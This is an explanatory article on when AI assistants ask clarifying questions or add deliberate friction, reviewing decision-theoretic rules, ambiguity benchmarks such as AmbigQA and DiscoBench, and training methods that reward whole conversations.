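# Clarifying questions and deliberate friction as ways to reduce over-hasty AI output

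## Clarifying questions, deliberate friction and the cost of a wrong guess

A clarifying question is one that an AI system asks the user, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants. Deliberate friction is a delay, extra step or limit that designers add to an AI tool so that the user engages with the task or the output. Researchers study both as remedies for over-hasty output, which the system generates before it or the user has settled what is wanted. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, make such output very easy to produce. They turn a one-line request into a page in seconds, and the page looks finished even when the system has guessed wrong.

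The question "Who won the US Open?" has more than one correct answer. In September 2026 Alexander Zverev beat Ben Shelton to win the men's singles at tennis (CBS News, *Alexander Zverev wins U.S. Open*, 2026). Three months earlier Wyndham Clark had won the golf tournament of the same name (ABC News, *Wyndham Clark wins his second U.S. Open title with wire-to-wire victory*, 2026). Even a user who clearly means tennis may want the women's champion or the winner from another year. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same question as an example. The system answers "Novak Djokovic" when the user wanted Coco Gauff, an error it could have prevented by asking "Which event?"

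Creative requests leave more open. "Write something about the new recycling rules" has a clear topic, but the readers could be households who need to know which bin to use or councillors who have to vote on the budget, and the text could fill a postcard or four pages. A capable system can write a decent text for every combination of reader and length, but most of those texts are no use to the person who asked.

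Better models do not remove this problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so a task can stay underspecified even for an assistant able to carry out every reading of it. Such omissions are common. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23% were difficult to answer well because something was missing. That count dates from when GPT-4 was the leading model, and users may have changed their habits since.

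### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. An underspecified request leaves out information needed to do the task as the user wants it. The US Open question is ambiguous about the sport, while the recycling request is underspecified about readers and length. Philosophers of language make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "uncle", which isn't ambiguous because it has a single meaning that covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother.

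Missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, whereas missing information leaves no trace there. A model can assume the missing value and answer confidently.

Researchers define "underspecified" differently, so a figure for how models handle underspecified requests means little without the definition used. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reserves the word for clearly posed problems that lack facts needed to solve them, such as a patient's test result. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps), uses it for both ambiguity and missing information. *LHAW* (2026), another agent test, keeps those two separate and also classifies gaps by how much they matter. Its researchers remove information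 from a task and run agents on what remains. They call the gap outcome-critical if the agents consistently fail and benign if the omission is harmless. Many gaps are benign, and users would find it very annoying to be asked about each one.

### What the system can do

The easiest response is to guess silently that the user means tennis and this year, and print a name. The next easiest is to make the same guess but state the assumption ("taking this to mean the 2026 men's singles") so that the user can correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write long reports, sorts their behaviour in a similar way, by whether an agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed that anything was missing.

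A system can also answer several interpretations of a request at once. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) instructs its model to give up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. This is the best reply to the US Open question, since "Zverev in tennis, Clark in golf" takes two seconds to read. It works less well for the recycling text, where the reader would have to read four drafts to find the right one.

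Sometimes the system can look the answer up. Earlier messages about golf would settle the first request, and last year's leaflet in a shared folder might settle the second. *AM-Bench* defines clarification as an explicit request to the user, or to whoever controls the agent, for information or permission, so it does not count these lookups.

Or the system can ask clarifying questions, though the number of questions matters. Herlihy and colleagues compare possible replies to "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" by how useful they are and how much effort they require from the user. "Yes, it is!" requires no effort but is nearly useless. A long answer about dress codes, fabrics and colours tries to cover every case. Asking what the person is wearing and what the dress code is gets the relevant information. If the system also asks about height, trousers and favourite colour, they call it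 interrogation, a label they apply to more than three questions. Their list also includes refusing to answer, which users rarely want when their request is incomplete.

### Friction acts on the person

These responses all deal with the request, whereas deliberate friction acts on the person. The best-studied form is cognitive forcing, which makes people reason for themselves before they see or accept an AI's suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace it to medicine and aviation, which used checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and the rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. With AI, cognitive forcing is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting output that is wrong or that one would have rejected after checking.

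Clarifying questions and deliberate friction both interrupt the user, and on a screen both can appear as a box with a question in it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the question would still be useful if the system discarded the answer. Asking "tennis or golf?" would serve no purpose. But suppose a writing tool asks a council officer to note, before the draft appears, what residents most often get wrong about their bins. Even if the tool deletes the note unread, the officer has thought about the problem and may read the draft more critically as a result.

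A clarifying question fails when the reply contains nothing the system can use, while friction fails when the person clicks through without thinking or gives up on the tool. Ghosh and colleagues note that, in earlier research, the forcing designs that cut overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Friction can also make sense when the request is clear, because a system can interpret it correctly and still get the facts wrong.

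### How people do it

Human conversation is full of small clarifications that people don't usually experience as interruptions. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. On their account, the speaker presents a contribution and the listener accepts it, and the contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. In one of their recorded exchanges, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. Alan had spoken the whole sentence at the start, but in Clark and Brennan's view he had not succeeded in asking his question until that side exchange was over. Acceptance usually takes very little effort, since the listener can nod, say "uh huh" or simply carry on with a relevant next remark.

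Clark and Brennan argue that people do this because they try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener. A speaker who is unsure how to describe something often offers a rough version and lets the listener help, since polishing it alone would take more work in total. On this view, a six-word prompt is a sensible way to start, and problems arise when the AI never helps to refine it.

How much checking is enough depends on the stakes. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit right, repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man arranging to meet a friend. If he hates being left waiting in public, he will want stronger evidence that the friend has understood. The medium matters too. Changing speakers takes little effort face to face and much more by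 letter, so letter writers pack more into each turn. A quick chatbot exchange falls between the two, while an agent that works for an hour on a single message is much closer to the letter.

Grounding does not always favour asking first. Acting and accepting correction is also a good way to reach understanding, provided the user can see the mistake and repair it easily. A relevant next remark is evidence of how the listener took the last one, and a draft is such a remark. A tennis fan who gets the answer "Wyndham Clark" knows at once that the system went wrong, but someone who wanted the previous year's champion and doesn't know the name "Alexander Zverev" can't tell from that answer that it is wrong. Clark and Brennan describe a trade-off between the consequences of a fault, the effort of repairing it and the effort of preventing it.

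### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory has a standard way of pricing that trade, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents:

*net value of asking = expected value of the best output once the reply is in − expected value of the best guess now − cost of asking*

The system asks a clarifying question if the result is above zero and otherwise proceeds with the task. It calculates the first term by finding the best output for each possible reply and weighting that output's value by how likely the reply is.

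Suppose there is a 70% chance that the recycling text is for households and a 30% chance that it is for councillors. A draft for the right readers is worth 10 and a draft for the wrong ones 2. Guessing "households" gives an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, while guessing "councillors" gives only 4.4. If the system asks who the readers are, it can write a draft worth 10 either way. Asking therefore gains 2.4 over the best guess, and is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than that.

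Now suppose a wrong draft is easy to fix. The user writes "no, it's for the councillors", gets a new version a moment later, and the episode is still worth 8. Guessing then yields 7 + 2.4 = 9.4, and the margin for a question shrinks to 0.6. If a wrong draft is again worth only 2 but the two readings are 95% and 5% likely, guessing yields 9.6 and the margin is 0.4. With two readings, the margin is the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by what a wrong guess loses. That gives 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 in the original case, and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 in these two.

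That product is also known as expected regret, and *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people follow it. In one experiment, 125 participants played roles such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. When they could not tell whether the customer wanted cocktails or soft drinks, they tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask if it was long. Listing everything is a third option besides guessing and asking, so the calculation should include it. If one slightly bland recycling text would be worth 8 to either readership, the best output without asking is worth 8, and the margin for a question drops from 2.4 to 2.

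In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to act or ask when an instruction was unclear. Some possible mistakes were trivial (opening the wrong kitchen cabinet) and others were serious (breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer). Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, while higher stakes added only about four. The direction fits the rule, but people strictly calculating the consequences would surely have given the stakes more weight.

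The rule explains why ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask. Zhang and Choi observe that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. The rule also separates valuable questions from merely informative ones. *LAVOIR* (2026) describes a system that routes customers' messages to the right team. When a customer complains vaguely about a return, the system asks about the seller and then the problem. It skips three other details because no answer would change where the message goes. A system designed only to reduce uncertainty might well have asked about all five.

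*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where a wrong guess is easy to fix. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a handful of weighted guesses about the user's intent and simulates the replies to possible questions. It asks only if that beats acting now, taking into account any correction the user might make afterwards. One test used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user, a language model that answers from a fixed brief. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method compared. In a simulated kitchen, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the best version satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, about six points more than a system that always asked.

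These results support a fairly strong version of the argument for acting first, that a good decision-maker often should not ask when mistakes are easy to correct. They don't support never asking, which did badly in most of the tests by Dong and colleagues. Their own system equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings, but did less well when questions carried a high penalty. At the highest penalty in one guessing game, it scored −0.96 while a system that kept quiet scored 0, so it was still asking when it should have stopped.

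### What the rule leaves out

The worked example assumes that the reply resolves the ambiguity. If half of all replies are useless ("whatever you think best"), the gain from asking falls from 2.4 to 1.2. Worse, the person making the request may not yet know what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says it isn't what was needed but cannot say what was, and the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. No clarifying question at the outset would have produced the right answer, because the manager did not know it. In such cases, it may be quicker to give the person a rough draft to reject.

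The example also assumes that the system can produce a 10 once it knows what the user wants. Zhang and Choi make this a condition for asking. If the model doesn't know who won the women's final, learning that the user meant the women's final doesn't help it answer.

Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both consider only the next question, which can make a system stop asking too soon. Suppose the recycling text has two open details, readers and length, and the system has a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. The draft is worth 10 points if both are right and 2 otherwise. Its expected value is 4 if the system guesses both, 6 if it asks about one, and 10 if it asks about both. If each question subtracts 2.5 points, the first alone adds only 2, so the system starts writing. Yet asking both would add 6 points and subtract 5. Asking them in a single message may subtract even less,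 which a fixed penalty per question cannot reflect.

Any estimate of the burden of asking is itself a guess. Tsvilodub and colleagues list time, effort, delay and the embarrassment of looking incompetent to a superior among the drawbacks, and other research examines how much interruptions disrupt people at work. Dong and colleagues add privacy, since an agent seeking information may ask about symptoms or personal preferences that the user would rather not share, and they say users should be free to decline. The probability estimates are also unreliable. In the same study, the models' estimates were reasonably accurate when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where a wrong guess does the most harm.

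Finally, under the rule, a wrong draft has the same value whether or not a question came before it. But a mistake does less damage when the person reads closely, and answering a question may change how closely they read. Suppose the council officer has just told the system who the readers are, and so trusts that the draft suits them. The question has then made an error about the readers less likely but any other error more likely to go unnoticed, and the rule includes only the first effect.

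## Tests in which models notice ambiguity and answer anyway

A model can decide whether to ask a clarifying question only if it first notices that the request is ambiguous, and it may notice and still answer without asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested noticing and asking separately. They used 425 unambiguous and 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators listed the possible readings of each question. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. AmbigQA also includes disambiguated questions, which are rewrites that each specify one reading, for instance by adding the year. The 575 ambiguous questions have 2,460 of these rewrites, about 4.3 each.

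Su and Cardie tested ten models in three settings. In ordinary answering, each model was asked to answer a question. In explicit judgement, it had to say whether the question was ambiguous and explain why. In behaviour classification, a separate model marked whether each response from the ordinary setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. They also repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages about the question added to the prompt, as a system with a search tool might do.

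The first two columns of figures show how often each model called a question ambiguous when it was given no passages. The last two show how often it asked a clarifying question when the original question really was ambiguous.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked, without passages | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
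| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

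Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked clarifying questions about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can often detect ambiguity but don't mention it unless asked, and they suspect that training rewards direct answers.

For these models, the evidence for the part of that conclusion about asking is solid, but the evidence that they know a question is ambiguous is weaker than the first column suggests, because six of the ten also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished them. GPT-4.1 flagged 52% of the disambiguated rewrites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had the widest gap between the two columns, about 24 points, which indicates a real but limited ability to recognize ambiguity.

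The classification also misses some good behaviour. It counts a response that lists all three Annies, or one that begins "in the 1982 film", as a plain answer, the same as a guess that leaves its interpretation unstated. The labels are also slightly inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused and almost never asked a clarifying question, yet the judging model put only 91.7% of its responses in the category for answers with no refusal or question. A difference between 0.3% and 0.7% is therefore meaningless. All ten models are also well behind current models.

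### Why retrieved documents silence the questions

Supporting passages raised the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made the models ask clarifying questions even less often, although a passage about *Annie* cannot show which version the user has in mind, and a page listing three casts is, if anything, a reason to ask. Su and Cardie suggest that the model treats a supporting passage as a cue that the question is answerable and stops considering other readings.

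Some models recognized ambiguity as well or better with the passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 64.0% of ambiguous questions and 29.6% of clear ones when given them, so the gap grew from 24 points to 34. However, the rate at which it asked clarifying questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. This is the clearest example of the pattern in the paper's title, since the model got better at spotting ambiguity but asked less.

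Without passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions and 5.4% of clear ones, which is no better than asking at random. With passages, the rates fell to 2.4% and 0.5%. It asked less often, but was about five times as likely to ask when a question was ambiguous as when it was clear.

### Measuring ambiguity

Asking a model outright whether a request is ambiguous produces many false alarms, so researchers also infer ambiguity from what the model generates. INTENT-SIM, a method by Zhang and Choi, samples the user's possible replies rather than the model's answers. Answers can differ because the request is ambiguous, but they also differ when the model doesn't know the facts, and no reply from the user will fix that.

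The model first writes a clarifying question about the request. It then plays the user and replies to that question ten times. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and each group's share of the ten serves as the probability of that reading. The ambiguity score is the entropy of those shares:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Entropy is zero when all the replies fall into one group, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more groups. One of Zhang and Choi's examples is the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations, and in 80% of the simulated replies the user means awards won. The score is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. Another example is the sentence "There, on the trunk", which a system has to translate into French. The trunk is the back of a car in 60% of the replies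 and a large storage chest in 40%. This gives a higher score, 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits, so a system that can ask only one question should ask about the trunk.

The score doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do. It also depends on how the model represents its users. If the model represents them all as tennis fans, "Who won the US Open?" scores zero, no matter how many golfers ask it.

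Zhang and Choi measured how reliably each method ranked requests that clarification would improve above requests that it would not. INTENT-SIM scored highest in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. In its best case, asking about the top 30% of requests captured 49% of the improvement available from asking about all of them. That is better than the 30% expected from random selection, but not reliable enough for a product.

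*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) compares answers from several different models, on the theory that models agree on clear questions and diverge on vague ones. It also uses a model to judge whether the question itself is missing something, because the two signals sometimes conflict.

Different answers do not always mean that a question is ambiguous, however. If one model places the Colosseum in Rome, another in Italy and a third in Europe, all three are correct. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true on a single reading. The capital of Georgia, for example, could be Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia is meant. By this test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged are not ambiguous. The same may apply to some of Su and Cardie's questions, which they treat as ambiguous because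 of scope. One asks where fighting happened in the First World War, and the answer could be Europe, the Western Front or a single battle. When explaining why a question was ambiguous, models cited scope much less often than people did, and under the stricter definition they would sometimes have been right not to cite it.

Under the stricter definition, however, "How should I organize my desk?" counts as unambiguous because all the sensible advice is compatible, even though the best advice depends on the desk. A request for a text about recycling rules would count as unambiguous for the same reason.

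### Ambiguous to which model?

"Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on how many of the correct answers it can supply. They use "world ambiguity" for the full set of correct answers and "model ambiguity" for those a particular model can supply. A model that can supply both names should ask which film the user means. If it can supply only one, it should answer, and if it can supply neither, it should abstain.

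To find out which answers a model can supply, Tang and colleagues have it list possible answers, write a clarified question to fit each one, and then answer those questions afresh. They count an answer if the model reliably gives it again. Most earlier measures, including INTENT-SIM, performed close to chance when used to detect model ambiguity. Those measures were designed for a different target, so the result suggests that the two kinds of ambiguity are distinct more than it refutes the measures.

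Su and Cardie's figures allow a rough check of whether lack of knowledge could excuse the models for not raising the ambiguity with users. Without passages, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 55.0% of the disambiguated questions, or about 2.4 readings per ambiguous question, so it usually knew enough to offer the user a choice. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 18.5%, or about 0.8 readings per question, so even if it had asked which reading the user meant, it often wouldn't have known the answer.

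Lee and colleagues object that such definitions tie ambiguity to one model and shift with every update. This complicates building a shared test, but it is hardly a problem for a company deciding how its own model should behave. A stronger objection is that a user who meant the 1967 film gets "Scarlett Johansson" and no hint that another film exists. A model may well know about the older film without knowing its cast, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes readings a model recognises but cannot answer. Adding "in the 2016 film" to the answer would at least let the user spot the mistake.

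### Stopping too soon in longer exchanges

A model often needs to ask more than one question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* introduces MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge, most of which leave out a known number of facts. The model can request facts one at a time and must decide when to answer.

Suppose the hidden answer is an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. If the model asks about gills and the animal has them, it must be the shark. Otherwise three candidates remain, and the model still has to ask about eggs and feathers. A model that says "dolphin" after the first question may be right, but only by luck. The researchers therefore record final sufficiency, which is whether the facts gathered leave only one possible answer, separately from whether the answer was correct.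 The distinction matters because guesses are often right. On an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete starting information alone.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always detected that something was missing. In the logic problems, they classified an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. When the answer depended on two missing facts, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Giving them the correct number helped only a little, because they still had trouble identifying which facts they needed.

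A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking, but stopping there was a serious mistake. For 12 of 14 models, a poor first question followed by a good second one led to sufficient information nearly as often as a good first question did, with a gap of at most five percentage points.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues in which a simulated user is precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong or unwilling to clarify. At each turn the model chooses between asking and answering. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 77.7% of first turns and 56.9% of second turns. Qwen2.5-7B in effect asked once and then answered regardless of the reply, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% in the first turn to 20.9% in the third.

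Other models had the opposite problem and asked too often. When the user declined to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped asking only 14.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice with precise users in only 36.8% of cases, and its usual mistake was to ask again when it already had enough to answer. Luo and colleagues adapted INTENT-SIM to these dialogues, but it lowered one small model's accuracy from 71.2% to 61.6% and raised another's only from 57.9% to 59.5%.

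### Search agents that keep searching

When search agents are unsure, they can search again instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which tests whether agents ask, using 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberately ambiguous points. One task begins with a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", which is true of both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks, a simulated user says the award was the bronze prize at a particular indie awards, which identifies the game. If the agent picks the wrong game, it can still find a publisher and continue, and no later step reveals the error.

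Tao and colleagues sorted the agents' behaviour at 146 ambiguous points that nine models had all reached:

| What the agent did | Average success at that point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Every model did best when it searched and then asked, but could have done this much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it at 54.8% of these points and Claude Opus 4.7 at 30.8%, while Hunyuan 3.0 guessed after more than three searches at 52.7%. Tao and colleagues suspect that an agent that keeps searching has often already seen several candidates but fails to ask which one is meant.

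The agents chose their own behaviour, so they may have searched longest at the harder points, which could explain why long searches did slightly worse than quick guesses. The gap between asking and guessing is too large to explain this way, but the test's design favours asking because it includes only ambiguities that a single clue can resolve, and the simulated user always has that clue.

Telling models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised their average accuracy on whole tasks from 28.6% to 33.7%. Their detection of ambiguity improved much more, from 45.3% to 64.9% on a score that penalises both missed ambiguities and needless questions. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions but completed slightly fewer tasks correctly. Asking often is a different skill from asking well. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them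 were on target.

### Is a low asking rate a fault?

Most of these tests count it as an error when a model answers an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, but users mean some readings more often than others. Zhang and Choi compared two versions of the same question-answering test. One weighted every reading equally, and the other used annotators' original answers as a stand-in for what people usually mean. Clarifying every question raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18.1 points with equal weights and by 10.0 points with realistic ones. The smaller gain amounts to one extra correct answer for every ten clarifications, so asking every time would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were at least ten times as bad as the nuisance of a question. A wrong answer is probably not that bad for a trivia question that the user can retype in five seconds.

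People working as assistants rarely ask for clarification either. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) classified turns in logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and in a set of dialogues where a person played the assistant. The AI systems and the human assistants both asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns. How often people ask varies with the task, however. In one set of dialogues in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), GPT-3.5 produced 84.8% fewer clarifications than people did.

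In the logs, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI systems and 3% of their turns with human assistants. The tasks were different, so the lack of clarifying questions can't explain the whole gap. Corrections also came in runs. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's turn tried to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous turn had also tried to fix one. Hard tasks alone may produce such runs, but the runs are still evidence against the assumption that one quick correction fixes a wrong guess.

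In Su and Cardie's test, the rate at which models asked clarifying questions hardly changed with ambiguity. This is better evidence of a fault than a low rate, which proves little by itself. A sensible default would still produce more clarifying questions when a question is ambiguous than when it is clear. Without passages, most models almost never asked, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked slightly more often about the clear questions. The fault is mild for short factual questions, and models could mostly fix it by stating in the answer which interpretation they chose.

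Guessing instead of asking does much more harm in a long search. DiscoBench's hardest tasks contain three ambiguous points. If success at each were independent, an agent that guessed quickly every time would have a 0.565³, or about 18%, chance of getting through all three. An agent that searched and then asked would have a 0.934³, or about 81%, chance, but would have to ask three questions.

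## Training a model to ask only when the answer matters

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to a message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models to guess. A rater who sees only the next reply can't see what a clarifying question would lead to, and may well choose a complete answer instead, even if it assumes something the user never said. Herlihy and colleagues had suggested the same cause a few months earlier, adding that raters may also misread what the user wanted.

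Both papers offer this as conjecture. *STaR-GATE* (2024), an earlier attempt to train a model on simulated conversations, cites evidence that RLHF is associated with fewer follow-up questions. The low asking rates in current models also fit the theory, but imitating human assistants, who seldom ask either, could also produce them.

### Labelling a reply by how the conversation ends

Zhang and colleagues still compare replies, but they judge which was better only at the end of the exchange. Their example is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback, and neither mentioned the other sport.

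Suppose two people send this query, one thinking of soccer and the other of the NFL. The method compares the answer "Cristiano Ronaldo" with the question "Do you mean soccer or American football?" in four steps:

1. A simulated user stands in for each person and replies to the question, one with "soccer" and the other with "American football".
2. The model answers each of them, with Ronaldo for the soccer fan and Burrow for the NFL fan.
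3. A program checks each final answer against the one that person expected. The question has satisfied both people, while "Cristiano Ronaldo" would have satisfied one.
4. The question becomes the preferred reply, and training raises its probability relative to the direct answer.

This procedure does not reward poor questions. If the model asks "This season or over a whole career?", both people say "this season" and the model still has to guess the sport, so it satisfies at most one of them. A direct answer does equally well, and Zhang and colleagues settle ties in favour of answering. Asking and answering directly also tie if both people meant soccer.

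The labelling used simulated users, not real people. Each correct answer recorded in a question-answering dataset stood for one user, and a trained model wrote that user's replies. A rare reading therefore counts as much as a common one. If 95 people in 100 mean soccer, the dataset may still contain one soccer answer and one NFL answer, and asking is then labelled as better than answering. The method also barely penalizes interrupting the user, since a question only has to satisfy one more simulated user than an answer does.

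Zhang and colleagues trained three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100. It rises with the share of expected answers the system finds and falls when it adds wrong ones. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Training | Queries it asked about | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 24.8 |
| Always ask, learned from examples | 100% | 31.5 |
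| Always ask, questions ranked by a model of single-reply preferences | 100% | 30.9 |
| Always ask, questions ranked by how the conversation ended | 100% | 36.5 |
| Ask or answer, learned from examples | 40% | 28.2 |
| Ask or answer, replies ranked by how the conversation ended | 57% | 29.1 |

The ranking model in the third row was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, judged by GPT-4, and it did not improve Llama 3's questions. This result partly supports the diagnosis, because it suggests that judging one reply at a time is a poor way to find good questions. But it doesn't test whether human raters prefer answers to questions.

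The result that matters for a real assistant is in the last row, and it is disappointing. Sending a random 57% of queries to the best always-asking model and the rest to the direct one would score about 31.5, more than the model that had learned to choose. That model's timing was slightly better than chance. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3 when it chose when to ask and 23.4 when the choice was random. But training one model both to ask and to answer directly seems to have made it worse at both.

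A separate classifier trained to spot ambiguity agreed with human labels more often (59.0% against 53.7%) but led to a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. Zhang and colleagues explain that their model doesn't ask a clarifying question when it couldn't use the reply. Tang and colleagues recommend the same for a model that knows only one of the possible answers.

Asking raised Llama 3's score even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user has the expected answer in its instructions, which could also explain the gain. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply can hint at it without stating it. In one training example, the user asks who won, the Red Army or the White Army, and the model asks whether the user means the Russian Civil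 War or a specific battle. The reply "a specific battle" leads to the answer "the White Army". Real users have to reply without knowing the answer, so the gain would probably be smaller with them.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

One extra exchange is enough for a trivia question, but a document usually takes longer and has no single correct version. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score each reply by its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. The reward for a conversation is:

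*reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity*

The reward is reduced by a penalty, λ, for each token (word fragment) that the user reads or writes. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, compared with 0.5 for code and mathematics. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. To value a reply, the system simulates three continuations of up to two turns each and averages their rewards. A four-page recycling text for the wrong readers would score badly, because its length adds to the penalty and the simulated user then has to ask for another.

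In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other first asks which splitting tool the user prefers, how the function should handle errors and whether the necessary package is installed. A judge model that rated only the helpfulness of the next reply scored the code higher. With two turns of simulated conversation included, the questions scored much higher because they led to a working function. This is a single example with a machine rater, but it shows the same bias that Zhang and colleagues suspect in people.

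The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did moderately better in simulated tests than the same model prompted to ask questions. Maths accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the similarity of its documents to a target text rose from 35.0 to 36.8. Interactivity rose from 62 to 92, but this is less impressive than it looks because training rewarded interactivity directly and the judge was instructed to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions.

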